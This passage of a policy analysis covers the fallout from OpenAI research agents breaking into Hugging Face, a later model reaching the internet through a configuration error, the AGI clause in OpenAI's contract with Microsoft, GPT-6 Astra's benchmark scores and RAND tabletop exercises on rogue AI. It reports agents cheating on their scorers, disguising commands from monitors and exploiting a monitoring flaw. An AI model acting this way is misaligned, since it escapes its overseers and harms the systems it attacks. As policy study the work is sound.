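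The California lawsuit went furthest. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, and he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified. Bonta didn't have to wait for a new AI law because the suit relies on general laws about nuisance and unfair competition, but a court may take years to decide whether those laws apply to OpenAI's conduct.

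Before the breach became an issue in court, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm that its chatbot allegedly did to users, including children. Those suits were separate from the breach, but they may have made a further lawsuit more attractive.

OpenAI responded faster. It shut down the research model that had driven most of the attack, delayed some of its most advanced training and, by late August, was also delaying the release of its next major model, Astra. The breach was one reason for the Astra delay, and OpenAI said the model's capabilities also called for stronger safeguards. In September a different research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws,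 which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

Employees also responded with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Some staff had been concerned before the breach. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job had been the danger of models cheating by exploiting the infrastructure around them, and that this danger was a reason for leaving to start a security company. The breach gave people with such concerns an example that outsiders could understand.

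### The White House Accord

The main federal response was a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's admission. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the companies as Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

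The administration had already chosen voluntary cooperation in its June executive order, and the breach did not change that basic approach. But it may have influenced what the companies promised. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to announce controls by the end of the month to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). That wording fits what happened at Hugging Face. They also agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the same deadline, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards would aim to have an independent committee review compliance by that January date.

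These deadlines make the Accord easier to check than a general promise to be careful, but a company that misses one breaks no law. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and could profit from stricter requirements, but her question is a good one. An auditor that depends on an AI company for its fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, and someone must decide whether the auditor is competent to examine systems that OpenAI's own staff had misunderstood.

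### What a warning shot needs

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". Some people who think advanced AI could be catastrophic hope a smaller accident will get governments to act before a catastrophe. For this to work, somebody has to notice the accident and disclose it, and people with power have to agree, at least roughly, on what caused it. They also need a remedy that deals with the cause, and time to apply it before attention fades or a worse accident happens.

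The Hugging Face breach was noticed and disclosed partly because the agents happened to attack a technology company that had good monitoring and was willing to publish what it found. A government department may learn of an intrusion much later, as the Medicare case shows.

People disagreed more about the cause. OpenAI described the agents as misaligned. Its investigators found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that some agents kept trying riskier methods when a task seemed impossible. Bonta rejected stories about "rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Alabama's attorney general treated the incident mainly as a data breach and a failure of oversight. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thought it proved that AI safety needed openness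 and broad access to AI for defenders.

These explanations can all be partly true, since a careless company can train a misaligned model. But they lead to different policies. Bonta's suggests penalizing companies for negligence. The misalignment explanation suggests research into misalignment, which might be necessary even if every company were careful. Delangue's suggests spreading capable models more widely, which many people worried about misalignment would oppose. DeLeo and colleagues described a similar link between explanations and policies after school shootings.

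This supports preparing a playbook that sets out who investigates an AI accident, what evidence the company must preserve and when testing has to stop, so that officials can begin responding before they agree on the cause. Without such rules, OpenAI decided what the outside investigators would study. It asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, although its agents kept breaking into the company's internal systems until 19 July. In the period they studied, about 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had disguised. Cotra and her colleagues could not rule out more serious tampering afterwards.

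METR has since called for independent investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first. That would help keep legislators from acting on a mistaken first account. METR has some stake in the proposal because it would be an obvious candidate for the work, but it also knows from experience what the investigators could not see.

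When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the requests were blocked by the models' safeguards, which could not tell defenders from attackers. The staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers and completed the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. They advised other organisations to choose and vet such a model before an emergency.

### The case against relying on shocks

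Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that warning shots probably wouldn't change much. He pointed out that governments had not stopped gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, even after COVID-19 killed millions of people. Restricting that small field should be much easier than restricting AI, which far more companies and governments want, so an AI accident would probably not be enough to get AI restricted.

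COVID-19 is an imperfect comparison because people disagreed about whether research played a part in its origin. An official could therefore take the pandemic seriously and see no reason to restrict laboratories. The source of the Hugging Face attack was clear once OpenAI had admitted it. But the attack did far less harm than the pandemic, so it put less pressure on governments.

Soares, Yudkowsky and others also worry that a shock can make policy worse. Frightened officials may choose whatever measure is most readily available, or one they already wanted for other reasons. The September 11 attacks helped supporters of invading Iraq make their case, although Iraq had not carried out the attacks. An AI accident could similarly lead a government to seize a powerful model for its own use, or to race a rival it suspected of having one. Preparation doesn't fully remove this danger, because the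 prepared plan may be a bad one.

So far, the record supports the critics' prediction of weak responses more than their prediction of harmful ones. None of the new measures listed above is a binding federal law, and the Accord leaves much up to the companies. OpenAI had more reason than anyone to learn from the July breach, yet another of its models got onto the internet in September. But the second pause was a serious response, and the states and senators put pressure on OpenAI that it would not otherwise have faced. Little of this looks harmful yet, though the lawsuits may lead companies to record and disclose less.

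Five months is also a short time for legislation. Congress took about a year to pass the Atomic Energy Act after Hiroshima, and almost seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill. An AI law could still follow, and later incidents could strengthen the case for it. We can't tell from the official inquiries how many voters followed the story or would punish a legislator for ignoring it. Delangue's appearance on national television in August shows that news of the breach reached beyond specialists, but not how much the audience cared.

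Cotra doubts there will be much more time. Compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the breach felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover, and she expected that within another six months agents could probably maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Those are her personal judgements, and nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Her narrower argument is stronger. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not human investigators, and they left a huge record of their actions. Agents that tried to hide from people might leave much less, and a company could keep whatever it found to itself. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported finding a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not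 verified the fixes.

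## Declaring AGI: OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company released GPT-6 Astra, which it had been delaying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. A year earlier he would probably have been more careful, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest early backer, contained a private version of a policy trigger, under which some of Microsoft's most valuable rights lasted only until OpenAI achieved AGI.

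### The AGI clause

The clause goes back to Microsoft's first investment in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation at the time that it needed a lot of capital and would raise some by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI could therefore take Microsoft's money without promising it rights to AGI, which OpenAI expected to matter most.

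The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It doesn't specify which people, or how to measure "most". The board was also a poor judge of whether AGI had been reached, because declaring it would have freed OpenAI from its biggest commercial obligation, and Microsoft would have had good reason to dispute the declaration.

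A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly used a more concrete test. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Under that test, Microsoft could lose its rights only after OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay it back in full.

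This was an odd test of intelligence. A system that could only design one extremely profitable drug might pass. Two companies with equally good AGIs might undercut each other until neither could earn $100 billion, and both systems would fail the test. The test was also less objective than it looks, because somebody would have had to predict the profits a system could generate.

The next revision came in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a more conventional for-profit company and needed Microsoft's consent. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, so Microsoft could ask for a lot. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got a 27% stake worth around $135 billion. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that its rights to OpenAI's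 models and products would run until 2032 even if the panel verified one.

Some terms still depended on the panel. Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. By OpenAI's account, the companies would also keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft had previously agreed not to pursue AGI without OpenAI, but could now do so alone or with other partners, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

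Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it. Getting AGI verified a year sooner would have saved OpenAI $10 billion, so Microsoft had good reason to want someone else to check the claim. The panel would have acted only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it protected Microsoft against a premature claim. A government would often have the opposite worry, that a company has AGI and isn't telling anyone, and a panel like this wouldn't act in that case.

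In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but other companies can now get one too. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge both took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead.

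| Version | Who would decide | What depended on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, under a $100 billion profit test | Much the same rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing, exclusive rights, access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Apparently nothing |

The parties never published a full explanation of why they kept changing the clause. Each revision either made the test more concrete or made less depend on it, and the last replaced it with dates and a cap, which are easier to check. This suggests that the two companies, despite excellent lawyers and seven years of practice, found it easier to stop relying on a definition of AGI than to agree on a good one. They could do this because their real aim was to divide up money. A government that wants to control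 what an AGI does can't solve its problem by putting a fixed date in the law instead.

### The claim for Astra

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide whether Astra was AGI. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

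Brockman's remark therefore had no legal effect, and it was good publicity for a product that went on sale the same day. Under the old contract, OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the remark would have been no more trustworthy, but a panel would at least have checked it.

He had changed his mind quickly. Earlier in 2026 he had put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%" and expected the rest within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. In September he also said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). This gradual arrival is close to what Altman and Christiano expected.

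Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations by Huang. In one, on a podcast in March, he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. He did not repeat that definition in September, and nobody had shown that Astra could meet it.

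### One model, two scores

The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games with no instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all of the games, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1%.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, gives Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize used the same model for both but changed the harness, the software that connects the model to the games.

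With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and lets it condense a long history and continue from there. OpenAI designed both features for its own models. Without them, even a very capable model may waste much of its effort working out what its earlier notes meant.

The difference outweighed the effect of extra thinking. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% through the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score. On the games that Astra solved both ways, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

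Both numbers are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the tools its maker built for it. A security agency should probably care more about the Provider Adapter number, because attackers and employers will both use whatever set-up works best.

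After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous best model. This was a mistake, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the site's own launch coverage left this out. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness, which is still a very large jump for one generation of models.

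It is harder to say how much of the 99.9% is due to Astra itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that retained reasoning and compaction tripled Sol's score. Sol's original score was so low that tripling it still left it far from 100%, which suggests that Astra itself contributed a great deal. But Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. Strands is advertising its own product, but if the result holds up, a model that nobody hailed as AGI can match Astra's score with the right software.

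ARC Prize also compared how many moves Astra and people needed. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and for each level it took the median number of moves among those who finished. Through the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI even after AI learned to win.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra arguably met that standard for one kind of game. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and ARC Prize had said at the outset that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

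### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, was more complimentary about Astra than his reputation suggests. In his first reaction, which gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces, he accepted that it seemed to be a real advance. He welcomed its use of explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had recommended for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts, but not sceptics, an early look at the model.

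He was much harsher about Huang. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right at least about the lack of evidence, since Huang's post only named a model and gave its chip count.

Marcus uses his own test, a list of ten tasks from a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Many adults can do some of them, such as following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh. Others include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two of the ten, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

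Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accuses him of moving the goalposts, since several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. The criticism is fair for the hardest tasks, because a person can have general intelligence without being able to win a Nobel Prize. But it doesn't apply to the film task. An AI system that can't reliably follow a story that a teenager can follow has a real gap in its abilities, however well it does on other tasks.

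### Which definition?

Some people thought AGI had arrived before Astra existed. The novelist Robin Sloan wrote in January 2026, "When exactly it arrived, we'll never know" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He reasoned that earlier landmark systems each had one purpose, such as playing Go or predicting the shape of proteins, whereas language models turned out to be general. The next month, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues argued for a similar view in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either.

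This is a good reply to anyone who insists on a machine that never makes mistakes, but it is less convincing about work. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. An employer deciding whether to replace a clerk would care more about those three hours than about whether the software was general in Sloan's sense.

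OpenAI's definitions don't help much. Besides the one about economically valuable work, it has described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". An expert quoted in Information Age asked in response, "Which humans? Smarter at what?"

Two groups of researchers have tried to define AGI more precisely. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with levels based on performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult at most tasks. Higher levels correspond to the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile, and performance better than everyone's. The researchers placed ChatGPT at the "emerging" level. They thought "competent" came closest to what most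 people had meant by AGI, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

Astra must be at least "emerging". The ARC Prize results are consistent with "competent", since Astra beat the median player at learning something new. But that level requires similar results across most kinds of mental work, and these results cover only puzzle games. The players were also a cross-section of the public, whereas Morris and her colleagues compare an AI system with people who have the relevant skill, such as accountants in a test of accountancy.

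*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Drawing on the psychology of human intelligence, it divides this into ten abilities worth 10% each, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, speed, and storing long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in August 2025, scored 57%. It scored zero for storing long-term memories because it couldn't keep learning from experience as a new employee does.

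Under this scheme, the argument about harnesses becomes one about memory. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn against crediting a model for workarounds, such as keeping a huge amount of text in view to compensate for being unable to remember it. The Provider Adapter helps Astra keep track of one game, which is probably closer to that workaround than to lasting memory. If Astra still scored zero for storing long-term memories, its total could reach only 90%, short of AGI, even with full marks for everything else. On the *Levels of AGI* ladder, the same weakness would matter only if it lowered Astra's performance on most tasks.

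| Definition | What it requires | Where that leaves Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Unproven |
| 2023 contract, as reported | Able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Depends on a forecast |
| ARC Prize | Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do | Shown for one kind of game |
| *Levels of AGI* | Matches the median skilled adult at most mental tasks ("competent") | At least "emerging", possibly "competent" |
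| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks on ten abilities | At most 90% without long-term memory |

In March 2026 a Google DeepMind team published another framework, based on psychology (Fortune, 2026). The team included Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI and had also worked on *Levels of AGI*. Some computer scientists avoid the term altogether. A government could apply either of the two detailed definitions and get a reasoned answer. But it couldn't expect those who disliked the answer to accept its choice of definition, because an AI company and its critics can each find a respectable definition that gives the answer they want.

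### What happened next

Governments carried on much as before. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the American government before release under a voluntary arrangement, and Forlini reports that Brockman declined to explain how the process worked. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that, by Brockman's account, the government asked for no changes. The European Commission could use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it was on the market, and neither arrangement depends on whether anyone calls the model AGI.

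Politicians in Washington did a lot about AI that month, but mostly for reasons other than claims about AGI. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea. The White House Accord came less than four weeks after Astra's release, but it seems to have been a response more to the Hugging Face breach than to any claim about AGI. Safety soon became a more pressing problem for OpenAI than how to define AGI, and safety concerns led it to abandon the planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

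Investors reacted more clearly to the news about OpenAI than to the news about AGI. On Tuesday 8 September, the first trading day after Huang's post, CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%, and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%. Nvidia fell 2%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the gains went to the companies most dependent on OpenAI because Astra had put it back in the lead. Investors could bet on OpenAI's lead without having any opinion about AGI.

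Halperin thinks share prices are the wrong place to look for signs of AGI. Even if AGI is real, AI companies could earn thin profits if they compete as fiercely as Uber and Lyft. Faster growth would also raise real interest rates, which would reduce what future profits are worth today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $82 now if the real rate is 2%, but only $39 if it is 10%. So AGI could in theory make Nvidia's shares fall.

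He would watch the real rates themselves. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, which is the same as setting *γ* to 1 in the earlier equation. If investors believed the AI executives who talk about growth of 5% or 10% a year or more, real rates would be somewhere near 10%, and they weren't. Real rates had risen by three to four points since 2021, but AI may not be the reason, because central banks spent much of that period fighting inflation. Bond investors as a group evidently did not expect explosive growth soon. They might still have thought Astra was AGI if they agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AGI would take decades to change the economy.

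In early November Marcus wrote that markets had lost $2.5 trillion in a day and that the AI bubble might finally have popped. By Halperin's argument, neither this fall in share prices nor the September rises can show whether investors had changed their minds about AGI.

Polls from the period are better evidence of how much people feared AI than of whether they believed AGI had arrived. Between 13 and 15 September, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and another 46% saw a significant or moderate risk. Pausing AI development was favoured by 48% and opposed by 31%. Several current and former Anthropic employees had warned publicly just before the survey that AI could kill everyone, so Astra was only one of the things on people's minds.

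YouGov came closer to asking about ability when it had Americans compare AI's thinking with that of 14 people, including politicians, celebrities and the respondents themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more respondents rated above AI than below it. Many people may already believe in something that sounds a lot like AGI, yet they haven't behaved as though the world had changed. However, YouGov didn't ask whether AGI exists, and someone can consider AI a better thinker than a politician without believing it could do the politician's job.

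September 2026 was therefore not Day 0, even though the president of a leading AI company and the head of its chip supplier both said that AGI was here. Their public announcements did not create common knowledge that AGI had arrived, because everybody could see that well-informed people disagreed. Siegler, who writes about technology companies, called the remark marketing and predicted that nothing would change overnight. Repeated claims of this kind may also make real AGI harder to recognise, because a voter who has heard Huang declare AGI three times has little reason to pay attention to a fourth declaration.

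Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports Brockman as saying that in a couple of years, people might look back and decide that AGI had been created around this time, perhaps with this model. If he is right, a law that took effect on the arrival of AGI would start about two years late, after companies had already been selling the system it was meant to control.

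## Exercises that rehearse the day

No government had to act when OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but some officials have practised for a day when they would have to respond to such a claim. RAND runs a series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis.

This kind of exercise is older than the idea of Day 0. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes exercises called "The Day After ...", which analysts had used to study nuclear proliferation and adapted to information warfare in 1995. They ran the new version six times in five months, using a scenario about a future conflict between Iran and the United States over a threat to Saudi Arabia.

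An AGI exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Its 10 to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise much like the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and takes their questions. The players then discuss options their staffs have supposedly drawn up and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. The players advise the president again and then review their first recommendations.

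Note-takers record the judgements the advice depended on, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished somebody had written. After several runs of a scenario, RAND's analysts compare the notes and publish a report. According to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025.

The series was motivated by an argument that RAND engineer Joel Predd made in a 2025 working paper, *Riding the Coming Wave*, and repeated with colleagues in one of their exercise reports. AGI could have enormous effects, but nobody knows what form they will take, so the US government probably can't rely mainly on policy made in advance and is more likely to make it in response to crises and particular incidents. It can still prepare for those crises, as armies prepare for wars they can't predict.

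American policy in 2026 partly fits the idea that governments wait for an emergency before acting. A single report about a jailbreak led the government to halt Fable 5, but Illinois signed its law on AI audits before the Hugging Face breach. The exercises can't show how often legislatures will wait, because every exercise starts with a crisis.

RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) also argues for planning early on political grounds, because some ideas that seem infeasible today will seem urgent and obvious after the event.

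### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, starting in the spring of 2025. In the first turn, somebody has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and the US government doesn't know who is responsible.

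The players cared most about whether China had done it, because their answer changed nearly everything else they wanted to do.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

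The players saw that choosing some of these options would rule out others. For example, a government that rushes forces towards Taiwan can hardly ask Beijing for access to Chinese networks in the same week.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals. Players in all four runs now said cooperation with China was vital. A president who had mobilised against China a week earlier would have antagonised the country whose help now mattered most.

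Waiting for proof also has drawbacks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran separate wargames in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they weren't sure whether a government was behind a cyberattack, according to its report as reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). In RAND's runs, players said that uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming would make them more aggressive. An official in a real crisis would probably feel both pressures at once. After the Hugging Face breach, it took five days for the public to learn whose AI was responsible, even though the victim cooperated and the developer confessed.

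The players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They called these "no-regret" responses. The name fits stronger defences, which would be useful after almost any attack, better than it fits isolating a data centre, which could hurt hospitals and banks that depend on it. The players admitted they didn't know how much economic damage their emergency measures would do.

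Predd and colleagues list what the players found missing:

- A way to shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems without shutting down all of them. Players in every run wanted to do this and thought the government would do it badly. It would need help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign.
- The ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, trace its owner and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many players noted that the people who could do this mostly work for private companies.
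- Ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the chaos.
- A way to attack the rogue agents. Ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.
- Communications that the agents could not have compromised.
- Backups for finance, food, health care and other essential systems.
- A back channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI, set up before anyone needed it.

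The two governments have since agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which would meet part of the last need if it works in an emergency.

The players also wanted written plans, including rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks. Two groups wanted a plan for talking to the public but disagreed about what it should tell people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others expected vigilantes to wreck equipment that the government needed to end the crisis. Two groups worried about the security of shutdown switches and their effect on civil rights.

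Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once rogue agents had spread as widely as they had in the second turn, so they stressed preparation. That conclusion depends heavily on the scenario. If RAND had confined the agents to one company's data centres in the second turn, the players might have worried less about national backups and more about who had the authority to enter them.

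### Other crises, other players

"Two Moonshots", an exercise that RAND ran six times, comes closer to Day 0. In the scenario, US intelligence first learns that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within twelve months. A leading American AI company then says it has crossed a performance threshold that it regards as AGI, and asks for direct government support.

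The company wants help, so it has a motive to exaggerate, and the government knows little about the system beyond what the company has told it. According to Predd and colleagues, the players needed to judge whether the company's technical claims, and those implied by the Chinese timetable, were true. The players also wanted to know whether the first country to reach AGI would have a lasting advantage.

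As with Robot Insurgency, a disputed fact led to opposite policies. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI. They often recommended more capital and looser energy regulation, and they saw a case for giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players more worried about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Better intelligence might narrow disagreement about what the company had built. It would do less to settle which danger was worse, because two officials who trusted the same test results could still fear different things.

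"Viral Uplift" is about the misuse of AI to create new biological threats. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Anton Shenk and colleagues at RAND report on ten exercises with 119 participants. The players debated whether AI merely made existing biological threats worse or changed them completely, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is one of the more convincing recommendations in the series because early detection should help with natural viruses as well as AI-designed ones, so its value doesn't depend on settling the argument about AI.

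Business and civil society leaders would have to react to Day 0 as well as the president's advisers. In the "Business and Civil Society" scenario, according to RAND's summary, players took the roles of these leaders and dealt with problems that AI had caused. Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026), in *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research. They think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time, because private firms do most of the frontier research and many of the effects appear in places that the state doesn't directly control. On the morning after Day 0, an employer may have to decide whether to keep using an AI system before the Principals Committee has made any decisions.

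RAND Europe has also used this format abroad, running exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Fifteen to twenty officials in each country played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights were open, meaning that anyone could download and run it.

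The government could not act against FlowGPT's developer without admitting its own mistake and damaging a company it had promoted as a national asset. It also relied on the developer to assess the risks. Once the open-weight model appeared, pressure on the developer could no longer end the attacks. The officials also disagreed about how widely to share intelligence about the threat. Sharing it only with trusted allies keeps it from potential adversaries, but stopping the attacks may require help from some of those adversaries.

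*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem when they should have been responding. They wanted governments to agree beforehand on when an AI incident becomes a crisis. They also wanted practical advice for the organisations most at risk, which they thought would help more than silence or a broad public warning.

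### Canada's scenarios and a game for Congress

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day exercise in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The participants considered five scenarios for the world in 2030 rather than playing through a single emergency. The organisers had built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

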